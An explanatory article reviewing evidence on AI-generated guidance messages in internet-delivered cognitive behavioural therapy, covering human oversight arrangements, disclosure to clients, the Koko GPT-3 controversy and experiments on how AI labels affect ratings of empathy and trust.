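# Human oversight and disclosure of AI guidance in internet-delivered psychological treatment

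## Guided internet treatment and the place of AI in it

Internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (ICBT) is a structured course of psychological treatment that a client works through online. It adapts cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and change the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem such as depression or panic going. The therapy relies heavily on practice between sessions. In ICBT, clients learn from modules of text, audio and video, and practise through written exercises. The first internet treatments reached routine care in the mid-1990s. *Internet-delivered psychological treatments* (Andersson, Titov and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers had run as many as 300 controlled trials by 2019. Public health services in Finland, Norway, Sweden and England now offer ICBT.

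In most programmes, a person supports the client through the treatment. This support, called guidance, is usually a short written message about once a week. The guide may be a psychologist, a nurse, a student or a trained coach. Language models can now write these messages too, and how much difference that makes depends on what the human guide was contributing.

### One client's week

*What I missed from my online therapist* (Sayar, Vøllestad and Nordgreen, 2023) describes the routine for clients with depression at a public outpatient clinic in Bergen, Norway. Clients first meet a clinician face to face for a diagnostic interview. They then work through a programme of eight text modules, and the clinic expects them to spend seven to ten days on each.

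A patient opens a new module and reads about behavioural activation, a standard technique for depression in which people plan and carry out activities they have dropped. She picks a few activities, tries them over the next days, writes up how it went and submits the exercise on the clinic's secure platform. A therapist reads it, sends feedback and introduces the next module. The two never need to be online at the same time. If the therapist hears nothing for a week, a secure message and a text message go out, and a phone call can follow.

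Clients also fill in symptom questionnaires. Topooco, Lindner and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-week Swedish student programme in *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*. Every week, clients completed the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27 and includes a question on suicidal thoughts, and the GAD-7, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21. The researchers compared each client's first score with the average of the next two weeks. They randomly assigned half of the clients who had not improved on one or both measures to closer support from their therapist.

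*Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Symptoms of Postpartum Anxiety and Depression* gives an unusually full list of what goes into the weekly message: warmth and concern, comments on the symptom scores, the key skills of the lesson, answers to questions, acknowledgement of difficulties, encouragement, reminders and risk management. Over eight weeks, the therapist sent each client about ten messages and made about two phone calls. Clients wrote back only about four times, so a guide often has to work from exercises and scores without a client message to answer.

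Guides do most of the tasks on that list in writing. The exception is managing risk, which can require a phone call. In the Canadian programme behind *Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, guides had instructions to call a client when a symptom score rose by five points or more, or when the client reported suicidal thoughts, had not logged in for a week, or asked for a call.

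### The guide's time and training

Guiding a client takes about 20 minutes a week. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) covers 54 studies and reports a mean of 215 minutes per patient over an average course of 10.6 weeks. A few very intensive services raise that mean, including a Dutch one that combined online modules with face-to-face sessions and reported 1,198 minutes. The median was about 146 minutes, or roughly 14 a week, which is close to the most common figure of 15 minutes a week in *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy. Ordinary therapy takes far more therapist time. In a British trial for social anxiety that Brunner and colleagues cite, the online treatment took 4.1 hours of therapist time and the face-to-face version took 18.4.

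The usual argument for using AI is that even this much therapist time limits how many people a service can treat. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, attribute this limit to the hours therapists spend reading what patients submit and drafting replies. That is probably true of some services, but 48 of the 54 studies in the review counted only direct work with patients. Brunner and colleagues asked nine Bergen therapists to log a typical week, covering 95 patients. The therapists spent 55 minutes per patient, with less than 15 of those on the platform and much of the rest on diagnostic interviews and medical records. These figures cover only one clinic and one week, but a language model that did all of the platform work there would free at most about a quarter of the therapists' patient-related time, and less if somebody had to check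 its messages.

Guides need not be experienced psychotherapists. The Finnish national service described in *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* employed psychologists, psychology students and nurses with extra therapeutic training, and gave each one day of instruction in internet delivery, text-based communication and the treatment protocol. Thew (2020) reports in *IAPT and the internet* that guidance in England often comes from "psychological wellbeing practitioners", who deliver the lower-intensity treatments and have training in the particular programme. In the Swedish student programme, 14 of the 16 guides were final-year psychology students.

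These guides work under clinical supervision, in which a senior clinician regularly reviews a therapist's work. The Swedish students had to attend supervision weekly and also worked from a manual with examples and a weekly checklist. The Bergen therapists meet with a specialist psychologist every week. *E-therapists' views on the acceptability and feasibility* describes a programme for parents of children treated for cancer, in which a licensed psychologist led a supervision group for about two hours a week. The group mostly discussed cases and clinical skills, with time for questions of risk.

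A supervisor who discusses cases once a week will not see every message, and some programmes have added closer checks:

- In Kingston, Ontario, the programme in *Comparison of online and in-person cognitive behavioral therapy* had every piece of written feedback reviewed before it went to the client. Its therapists spent 15 to 20 minutes on each one, working from templates.
- The 2017 protocol *Guided internet-administered self-help to reduce symptoms of anxiety and depression among adolescents* has the supervisor read logged messages continuously, and sets aside a 15% sample for formal scoring against the treatment manual.
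- The Finnish service built a live report that showed how many of each therapist's patients had gone two weeks without contact or a login.

All of these checks were meant for human writers.

### How much of the benefit comes from the guide

The best-known result in the field is that ICBT works about as well as face-to-face therapy. Hedman-Lagerlöf, Carlbring and colleagues (2023), in *Therapist-supported Internet-based cognitive behaviour therapy yields similar effects as face-to-face therapy*, pooled 31 randomised trials with 3,053 participants and found a difference of g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.14. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 counts as small, so even a small average advantage for either treatment is unlikely. The estimate has hardly changed since 2014, when an earlier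 review in the same series pooled 13 trials and found g = −0.01. Results for individual conditions are less certain, because most had only one or two trials and generalised anxiety disorder had none.

Hedman-Lagerlöf and colleagues counted a programme as ICBT only if a therapist gave some form of guidance. The near-zero difference they found therefore applies to therapist-guided programmes, and may not hold when software writes the feedback.

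For depression, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) compared guided and unguided treatment using individual patient records in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. Guided treatment did better overall. Its benefit was larger in people with moderate to severe depression, while the two forms did about equally well in people with mild symptoms. For eating disorders, *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons and found an advantage for guidance of g = 0.26. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this means the average guided client ends up better off than about 60% of unguided clients.

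Those comparisons were between guided and unguided treatment. A service considering AI needs to compare human guidance with automated guidance, and here the gap is narrower. *Man vs. machine* (Koelen et al., 2022) brought together 31 trials, with 6,215 participants, that compared types and degrees of online guidance. Human guidance beat technological guidance by g = 0.11 on symptoms, which by the same reckoning puts the average client with a human guide at about the 54th percentile of the technological guidance group. The advantage in adherence, or how far people kept up with the programme, was larger, between 0.26 and 0.29. Better-qualified guides did not get better results. These trials predate current language models, so they do not show how a system that reads a client's exercise and responds to it would compare.

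Newer figures for depression narrow the gap further. A 2026 network meta-analysis of 141 randomised trials with 32,197 participants found that structured clinical guidance beat care as usual by g = 0.42, brief and partly standardised human coaching by 0.31, and automated support by 0.30. The differences between the three were not statistically significant. Contact with a person before treatment, such as a screening call or diagnostic interview, also seems to matter. Clinical guidance was more effective than every other kind of support when clients had no such contact, but the levels of support did not differ reliably when they did. These results need some caution because direct and indirect comparisons did not fully agree and only 45 of the trials had a low risk of bias. In those 45, automated support ranked first. Still, the results suggest that a service that automates the weekly messages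 but keeps the opening interview is making a smaller change than one that also drops the interview.

These averages show little of what the guide contributes, but patients' accounts fill in some of it. Seittu, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *Therapists' Role in Patient Adherence to Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, interviewed 89 former patients of the Finnish service. Many valued small gestures in the text, such as praise for a modest achievement or a sign that the therapist had read what they wrote. One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder said she could do the exposure exercises only with the therapist "there in the background". All the interviewees had a human guide, so they could not say whether software would have served as well. But if part of the help lies in believing that a person is there, the same words might work differently once the client knows that a machine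 wrote them.

Human guidance also has shortcomings. When the Bergen clinic asked 579 patients what they had missed in the contact with their therapist, Sayar and colleagues found that 219 of the 608 answers named a shortcoming. The most common, in 76 answers, was the wish to meet in person. Another 33 answers concerned waiting; one patient finished modules quickly and then had to wait for the therapist's one day of the week. AI guidance could fix the waiting, but it is less clear how it would help with the lack of understanding or authenticity that 21 answers described.

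The content of the messages probably matters too. Sayar and colleagues summarise two small studies of this. In one, of 44 patients with generalised anxiety disorder, flexibility about deadlines was associated with worse outcomes. In the other, of 42 patients with depression, affirming messages were associated with better outcomes. Correlations in samples this small prove little, but they suggest that whoever checks a message should look for more than false or dangerous statements, because a friendly reply that excuses missed exercises could also be a poor one.

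If human contact is part of what works, then replacing it is a clinical change as well as a saving. The change might still be worthwhile, because someone on a long waiting list may otherwise get no treatment at all, and a small loss of benefit per client could be acceptable if many more people are treated. This is a reason to test the substitution as one would test a new treatment, which the Stockholm trial *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026) was designed to do.

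### AI guidance, disclosure and human oversight

AI guidance is guidance that a language model or chatbot writes, whether or not a human checks it. The term covers AI drafts that a therapist sends after a quick look, as well as chatbot replies that no human monitors.

Those two cases can look identical to clients, so disclosure involves telling them both that AI writes or helps to write what they read and what the human does. A client who knows only that a service "uses AI" cannot tell whether a person will notice a message about suicidal thoughts. In 2023, researchers in the field called for both disclosure and human supervision.

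Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can see, correct or stop AI guidance. It comes in several strengths:

- Under review before sending, a human must approve each AI message before the client sees it.
- Under monitoring after sending, the AI replies at once and a human reads the messages later, stepping in where needed.
- Under alert-based oversight, a human looks only at the cases that an automatic rule or classifier flags.
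- Unsupervised AI guidance is AI guidance that no human reads in the ordinary course.

Human guides have worked under versions of most of these arrangements. Kingston used review before sending, the 2017 protocol provided for monitoring afterwards, and the Canadian five-point rule works much like an alert. Unsupervised AI guidance most resembles the self-guided programme, but a large difference is that a clinician can read all of a fixed programme before any client uses it.

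## The 2023 editorial and its reasons for disclosure and supervision

The discussion of language models in ICBT opened with the editorial *A new era in Internet interventions*, which went online in the journal *Internet Interventions* on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its four authors knew guided treatment well. Per Carlbring of Stockholm University and Gerhard Andersson of Linköping University had worked on the 2023 review that compared ICBT with face-to-face therapy. Heather Hadjistavropoulos leads an ICBT service at the University of Regina in Canada, and Annet Kleiboer studies online treatment at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Carlbring has since received honoraria from OpenAI, which he declared in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*.

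That trial report cites the editorial for two possible uses of AI. It could act as a coach that explains the treatment at any hour, and it could write clinically informed feedback, for instance using Socratic questions that lead clients to test a belief for themselves. These uses need different oversight. A therapist can read a weekly feedback message before it goes out, but a service can approve a coach's immediate replies overnight only if it has staff on duty.

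*Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments* (Vlaescu, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026) cites the editorial both for the new possibilities and for a worry about the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals. The editorial's four authors asked the field to "carefully study client preferences, the effects, and consequences", as quoted in *Artificial intelligence as a virtual coach in a cognitive behavioural intervention* (Johnson, Egan and colleagues, 2024).

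This request implies some support for disclosure and supervision, because clients can't have a preference about AI guidance if they don't know they are getting it, and a service won't learn much about the consequences if nobody monitors them. Two months later, a working paper from another group explicitly called for both. *Combating the gold rush-mentality in AI and mental health care* (Walsh, 2023) reports the working paper's position that patients must know they are talking to a bot and must be able to opt out, and that humans should make the final decision until the technology is proven.

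### How much of the work to hand over

Before ChatGPT, *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (Miner, Shah and colleagues, 2019) described four ways to provide therapy. Humans can do everything, or a human can deliver the therapy while software listens and points out symptoms or techniques. An AI can also talk to patients, with or without a clinician's supervision. Miner and colleagues expected supervised AI to widen access only to a point, because it still takes clinicians' attention. They listed its effect on quality as unknown.

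None of the four quite fits a therapist who approves drafts, because the supervised AI in this scheme talks to the patient directly. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), which began as a 2023 working paper, does cover that case. The paper's own scheme borrows from self-driving cars. At the assistive stage, a model does small jobs such as collecting a sleep diary from a patient with insomnia. At the collaborative stage, it drafts the new sleep schedule, and the therapist checks and adapts it before the patient sees it. A fully autonomous model would deliver the whole treatment itself.

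Stade and colleagues also count a chatbot as collaborative if a clinician monitors the conversation and steps in when needed. A therapist who approves drafts can stop a harmful message before it reaches the client, whereas one who monitors a chatbot may only be able to respond afterwards.

Johannes Eichstaedt, who co-wrote the working paper, told Walsh that developers should find and solve all the problems of one stage before moving to the next, and that this would take decades. The field has moved faster. By 2026, Carlbring and Andersson had themselves co-authored a trial of two fully AI-delivered smartphone treatments for social anxiety, and *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback* describes the resulting drop in symptoms as moderate.

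Some of the early arguments for keeping humans involved have also weakened. Vilaza and McCashin (2021), in *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?*, looked at commercial CBT chatbots that worked without a therapist and argued for a hybrid of human and machine, mainly because they thought the language technology of the time probably could not offer the trust, respect and empathy of a therapeutic relationship. This has since become less obvious. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) had 140 people rate replies from ChatGPT and from human mental health professionals without knowing which was which, and ChatGPT scored higher on authenticity, professionalism and practicality. These ratings don't show that ChatGPT can offer a therapeutic relationship. Still, an argument for disclosure or supervision that depends on AI writing badly will not last, so it is worth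 asking whether each reason would hold if the AI's messages were as good as a human guide's.

### Why clients should know

Consent is the reason that depends least on the quality of the AI guidance. Stade and colleagues take their standard from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, under which people should know that an automated system is in use and understand how it contributes to outcomes that affect them. Vilaza and McCashin want users to know how far the product has been validated, though they admit that it is hard to decide how much detail to give without overwhelming people. Miner and colleagues point out that patients don't expect a human therapist to remember every conversation perfectly and forever, but software can store and analyse all of it. A client who believes that only a therapist reads her exercises may therefore write things she would not have shared with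 a computer system.

These reasons still apply if the AI's messages are good. Better-qualified human guides did not get better results in the trials, but a client whose guide was a psychology student would still have a fair complaint if the service had called the student a licensed psychologist.

The argument from trust is more speculative. Stade and colleagues warn that hidden AI can damage trust in the whole profession, and note that some start-ups had already been criticized for hiding its use. The dispute over the peer-support service Koko is the best-known case. Miner and colleagues suggest that a patient who loses trust in an AI may trust human clinicians less afterwards. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, a 2026 interview study about supportive messages, one participant compared hidden AI to finding a cardboard cutout where a person should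 have been, and asked how much more alone someone could feel.

Against this, a service provider might reply that clients will never find out, and from the wording alone they probably wouldn't. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed clinicians who tried to tell AI advice from expert advice did about as well as chance. They also gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written, which suggests that disclosure would lower people's ratings of AI advice. Jain and colleagues also found that disclosure had a negative effect, but a limited one. When 111 of their raters saw the messages again with the sources named, opinion shifted towards the human replies only on authenticity.

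If AI guidance were as good as human guidance, hiding its use would protect a small advantage in how clients see the messages, but risk a much larger loss if a leak, a former employee or a client's question revealed the truth. The risk doesn't seem worth taking, particularly as the Stockholm trial detected no effect on symptoms from what clients believed about the source, although it was too small to rule one out.

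The editorial called for research on preferences, and the most direct answer so far concerns the client's choice of helper. Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 85 students with perfectionism to a four-week self-help workbook, either alone or with suggestions for putting questions to an AI tool such as ChatGPT. At the start, 8.5% of the students said they would most like support from AI, while 25.6% preferred a human available on demand. In the AI group, the share preferring AI rose from 8.3% to 36.8% by the end.

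The second figure represents 7 of only 19 people, because many participants had stopped answering surveys. Those who kept answering may also have been the ones who liked the AI. Most of the rise came from students who had been unsure or had wanted no support, so there is little evidence that those who wanted a human changed their minds. Psychological outcomes did not differ between the groups. The study still suggests that a preference stated before treatment can be a poor guide to what a client will accept after trying it.

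If AI and human guidance are equally good, the case for a right to a human guide is weaker, because clients who get the AI lose less, but the case for asking clients which they prefer is just as strong. Offering that choice costs money. In the Stockholm trial, 49% of participants said beforehand that they would prefer human feedback and 13% preferred AI, even though the recruitment material had mentioned AI. A service that gave a human guide to everyone who wanted one might lose about half of what it saves by using AI. It could reasonably offer AI guidance now or a human guide after a wait, but clients would need to know what both options are to choose between them.

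### Why a human should supervise

The most familiar reason for supervision is that the AI may give bad advice. Vilaza and McCashin describe an exchange, exposed by the BBC in December 2018, in which a 12-year-old told the CBT chatbot Woebot that he was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, then praised him for how much he cared about connection.

Stade and colleagues class Woebot, which closed in 2025, as rule-based rather than a language model, meaning that people wrote its replies and the software chose among them. Somebody had therefore written that sentence in advance, probably with a much milder problem in mind. A reviewer who hadn't read the boy's message might have seen nothing wrong with it. Language models can respond to what a client wrote, so they are less likely to fail in this way, but anyone who checks their drafts also needs to see the client's message.

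If AI messages were as good as human ones on average, this reason would be weaker but would still apply, because rare failures have little effect on an average. If one AI message in a thousand were dangerous, a trial in which 100 clients each received ten messages would have a 37% chance of including no dangerous ones. A service with 5,000 such clients a year would send about 50. Human guides make serious mistakes too, and Stade and colleagues are right to warn against holding AI to a standard of perfection that humans don't meet. They suggest grading errors by seriousness instead, so that missing a mention of suicide is unacceptable but getting a partner's name wrong is tolerable. On that approach, what matters is how often AI and human guides make serious errors, and measuring that takes far more messages than comparing average symptom scores.

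Missed risk is a separate problem, because an AI can write an excellent reply to a suicidal client when nobody is there to phone for help. Stade and colleagues list missed suicide risk among the dangers of full autonomy. They also worried that a model with a short memory might lose track of the fact that a patient owned a gun. This is less of a concern now that models can handle much longer texts, including a few months of weekly messages.

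Someone still needs to act when a patient threatens harm. Miner and colleagues recall the Tarasoff case, which began in 1969 when a therapist at the University of California did not warn a woman that a patient had spoken of killing her. The patient killed her, and her family's lawsuit established that clinicians can have a duty to warn. When Miner and colleagues wrote, it was untested whether any such duty passes to an AI or to the company behind it.

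This reason would still apply if the AI's messages were perfect, but it requires only that a clinician be able to act, not that one read everything. Vlaescu and colleagues describe automatic notifications on Iterapi, the Swedish research platform they run, which can alert therapists when a client's answers suggest suicidal thoughts or when the client scores above 20 on the PHQ-9. Such rules work on questionnaires, so they will miss a client who scores 14 and writes something alarming in an exercise about sleep, unless a person or a classifier also reads the exercise.

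Responsibility is unclear for a related reason. Stade and colleagues ask who would be responsible for malpractice by a fully autonomous system, and Vilaza and McCashin suggest that chatbot makers adopt the methods health workers use to maintain standards, including supervision and structured criteria for clinical judgement. Better messages would harm fewer clients, but any client who was harmed would still need someone to hold to account. Naming a reviewer makes her formally responsible, but this is unfair to her and of little use to the client if she has too many drafts to read properly.

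The remaining reason for supervision is the unknown effects, which were the editorial's own concern. Vilaza and McCashin found in 2021 that nobody had independently studied the long-term effects of automated CBT. Stade and colleagues wonder whether a bond with a chatbot might change a person's other relationships or social skills. Unknown effects are the only reason for supervision that good evidence could remove, but equal symptom scores at the end of a nine-week course would not be enough.

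### Whether review cancels the saving

The main objection is that supervision uses up the time AI was supposed to free. Stade and colleagues warn that drafts needing a lot of correction may not save much time, and that busy therapists may stop checking them, especially if their employer has given them more clients because they have AI's help. This second risk is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

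The seriousness of the objection depends on what the reviewer reads. Suppose a guide spends 15 minutes a week on a client, five reading the exercise and symptom scores and ten writing the reply. A reviewer who reads the exercise and then the draft might need seven minutes, saving about half the time. At the Bergen clinic, where work on the platform took up about a quarter of therapists' patient-related time, that would free roughly a seventh of the total. A reviewer who reads only the draft might need two minutes, but she would catch only the errors visible in it, and the Woebot reply shows how much she could miss. Reviewing only the draft also creates a problem for disclosure, because a client who is told that a psychologist reviews every message will probably assume that the psychologist has also read what the client wrote.

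Vlaescu and colleagues give the fullest reply from anyone who wrote the editorial. On Iterapi, staff export client data with identifying details removed, a model on a separate server drafts the feedback, and therapists run a set quality check on each draft before it returns to the platform. They write that connecting a model directly would be technically easy, but they chose to keep it separate to protect clients' data, keep a clear record of what the AI wrote, and let evidence and clinical judgement determine how quickly AI is introduced.

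The first two are good reasons for the separate server, but they don't require a therapist to read anything, because software can strip out names and keep a log. Only the argument about pace supports having a therapist review every message, and it does so for as long as the evidence is missing. Such review is reasonable on a research platform, where the purpose is to learn how the treatment works and a slower process does relatively little harm. It is harder to defend indefinitely in a service with a long waiting list, where therapists could spend those hours treating other people.

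Services also need to learn from review if they are to justify relaxing it later. In the Stockholm trial, which used this set-up, the psychologist approved every AI message unchanged. The drafts may all have been good enough, or the checking may have been too light, and the approval count alone isn't enough to tell which. Stade and colleagues propose research on how many cases a clinician can safely oversee. A service would need that figure to work out what supervised AI guidance costs.

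### Making "trustworthy" measurable

If supervision is meant to last until an AI system has earned more freedom, someone has to decide what standard it must meet. The usual standard is that it be "trustworthy", a word that Svensson, Osika and Carlbring (2025), in *Trustworthy and ethical AI in digital mental healthcare*, think should be used with care. Some philosophers hold that software can be reliable but never trustworthy, because trust belongs between parties who can feel for each other and answer for what they do. Svensson and colleagues share the concern about treating machines as people, but they are reluctant to drop the word because trust is so central to the relationship between patients and clinicians. They also warn that patients may trust an AI so much that its decisions override their own.

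Their solution is to define trustworthiness by performance. An AI system would count as trustworthy if it adhered consistently and measurably to ethical principles such as respect for human autonomy, nonmaleficence (not doing harm), fairness and transparency. They suggest using the assessment list that accompanies the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines as a baseline. Developers and clinicians would then add measures specific to mental health, such as clinical safety, patients' autonomy in choosing treatment, and continuous audits of fairness.

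Svensson and colleagues match their four principles to five of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, leaving privacy and accountability unmatched. Omitting accountability is odd because they name gaps in responsibility as a central concern in the commentary, and because accountability is among the reasons for supervision that better AI does least to remove.

They also set no thresholds, and "measurable" means little until a service decides what to count. To measure missed risk, an ICBT service could count how many client messages about suicide led to a phone call within a day. To measure disclosure, it could ask clients three weeks into treatment who writes their feedback and who reads it before it arrives, and count how many answer both correctly.

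## Koko and the experiments on telling people that AI wrote a message

The dispute over Koko, an online peer-support service, began on 6 January 2023, three months before the editorial appeared. Rob Morris, a co-founder, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to support about 4,000 people. Many readers of his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* (2023), concluded that Koko had hidden this from the people it was helping. Morris replied that those people had known from the start.

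### What Koko tested

Koko is a free service whose users support each other. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko claimed on its website to have over 2 million users, most of them adolescents. On the chat platform Discord, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), a simple chatbot asked users to describe a problem and pick out their most negative thought about it, then passed the post to another user. While users waited for a reply, the chatbot asked them to help someone else by choosing a stock opening such as "I've been there" and adding a few sentences. The people writing replies were not acting as clinicians, and many had come for help themselves.

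In October 2022, Koko also gave these helpers the option of having GPT-3 draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject. Morris said the test involved about 30,000 messages, but accounts differ on what that number refers to. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* treats it as the number of AI-assisted messages sent. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* reports that Koko offered drafts on 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted about half of them.

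Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone (p < .001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Morris's thread gives no average ratings, so the size of the advantage is unknown. If recipients rated 15,000 messages of each kind, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would produce that p-value. Helpers also chose when to use a draft, and may have done so on easier posts. Still, the result is plausible. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy towards someone seeking support, especially people who had previously found this difficult.

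Koko withdrew the feature after a few days anyway. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote in the thread. He thought a machine's sympathy feels empty because the machine has no experience of life and makes no effort, and compared it to getting an e-card instead of a card somebody went out to buy. He later told Gizmodo the messages felt "kind of sterile".

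### Who approved the messages, and who knew

The critics asked whether a human had approved each message and whether the recipient knew that AI had helped write it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

An AI draft went out only if a helper sent it, which is formally the same arrangement as a psychologist checking drafts in a clinic. But Koko's helpers were other users, and they replied in well under a minute. Morris told Vice that over time he could tell which messages the helper had left largely unedited. In the same article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was pushing that responsibility onto the community members who used the system.

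Whether recipients knew that AI had helped write the messages is harder to establish. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had not informed them. Morris answered that every AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" and that Koko had introduced the idea to people when they joined. He told Gizmodo that by "people" in his tweet he meant himself and his team. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) repeats that recipients could see the bot had helped, and New Scientist updated its article to include Morris's account.

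If Morris is right, recipients could see the note when they gave the higher ratings. The line about the messages no longer working would then describe how the staff felt, and Koko's data would be weak evidence against the idea that disclosure spoils a message.

But even a note on every message may inform few people. Morris said that recipients "could decide to read or not". A bot also took down users' problems and guided the whole exchange, so someone could easily have read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" as meaning that the bot had delivered the message, particularly as Koko's Discord page promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". In his statements, Morris mentions no attempt to find out what recipients had understood.

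Koko did not ask an institutional review board, the kind of committee that vets research on human subjects in the United States, to approve the experiment. Morris argued that a university would have classed the work as exempt from informed consent because Koko collected no identifying information. According to Popular Science, he also called the feature "opt-in", but the choice he described in interviews was the helper's. A recipient who learns from a label that AI helped with a message has had no chance to decline it. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside standard care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose".

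### What the label does and what the words do

Koko could not separate the effect of telling people that AI wrote a message from the effect of the writing itself. The simplest experiment that can do this shows everyone the same text and changes only the stated author.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this with 2,280 people in two studies. Participants read four short exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, one of them about agoraphobia. The stated author was a doctor, an AI, or an AI working with a doctor. In the first study, people who saw the AI label rated the advice as less empathetic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than people who saw the doctor label did. These effects are small, since Cohen's d is read in the same way as Hedges' g. In the second study, the pattern was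 the same, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved.

Advice labeled as coming from "AI plus doctor" did no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone, which suggests that services may not reassure clients by mentioning a human reviewer. Reis and colleagues point to another study in which people trusted the combination more after hearing that humans would definitely make the decisions, so the exact description of the human's role may matter.

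People may mark down a message from a stranger almost as much as one from AI. In *The illusion of empathy*, a 2025 experiment, participants rated a message for authenticity before and after learning who wrote it. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the author was AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when the author was an unknown person, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when the author was a friend. Judging by these figures, the raters cared mostly about whether the author was close to them. A guide in ICBT also starts out as almost a stranger, and becomes more familiar only by answering the client week after week.

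In practice, AI and human messages also differ in wording, and disclosure can offset the advantage that AI's wording often has. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the real and the stated author separately, so some participants received a false label. Participants felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but believing that it came from AI made them feel less heard. With truthful labels, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by AI and by humans.

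Other studies put the balance in different places:

- Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred the AI's text by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but were less satisfied when told that the author was AI than when told it was human. More than 75% were satisfied in either case.
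- Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than human ones even with the authors shown, and even when the humans were trained volunteers from Toronto crisis lines. Those volunteers normally help people by telephone, however, so the written task may not have suited them.
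- In a newer experiment by Gagan Jain, which PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reported in 2026, 84 graduate students in clinical psychology gave AI the higher empathy ratings only until they knew the source.

Jain and colleagues compared blind and informed ratings of replies to ten everyday problems, written by ChatGPT and by master's students in clinical psychology. When raters knew the sources, the human replies averaged 37.7 for authenticity and ChatGPT's averaged 34.9 (d = 0.45). Surprisingly, ChatGPT's ratings hardly changed from the blind condition, while the ratings of the human replies rose on all three qualities, by between 0.42 and 0.57 standard deviations.

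This rise is odd, because raters in the blind round had thought that all of the replies came from human counsellors, so the label told them nothing new about the human ones. Perhaps those replies seemed warmer next to replies labelled as AI-written. But some of the rise could have nothing to do with disclosure, because 29 of the original 140 raters did not return, the researchers could not match each remaining rater's scores across the two rounds, and no comparison group rated the replies blind a second time.

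*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports a much larger difference in ratings than Reis and colleagues found, but it may not reflect the effect of disclosure. In the study, 43 clinicians rated answers to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, they gave an average of 4.12 to answers they believed an expert had written and 2.42 to those they attributed to AI. The clinicians were guessing who wrote each answer, and were right only 45% of the time. They may have attributed some answers to AI because they found them cold, in which case the low ratings led to the belief rather than resulting from it. Reis and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so their smaller effects are a better guide to how much disclosure would lower ratings.

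Readers will guess who wrote a message if a service doesn't tell them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a 2026 experiment on political messages, 31% of the people who saw no label thought AI had written the text, and only 39% thought a human had. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes another experiment, in which AI wrote every reply but some were labeled as human. The more readers suspected that AI had edited these "human" replies, the less empathetic they found them. A service that doesn't disclose AI's role may therefore still face part of the small penalty for disclosure, without getting the chance to explain what its therapists do.

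### What patients and young people ask for

Most people say they want to be told when AI is involved in their care, even in a small role. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 American adults in September 2022 for *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*. Of these, 95% thought it at least somewhat important to be told if AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment. For a small role, 90% thought so, although the share calling it very important fell from 73% to 51%. Given these answers, a service could not assume that clients consider an AI-written first draft too minor to mention.

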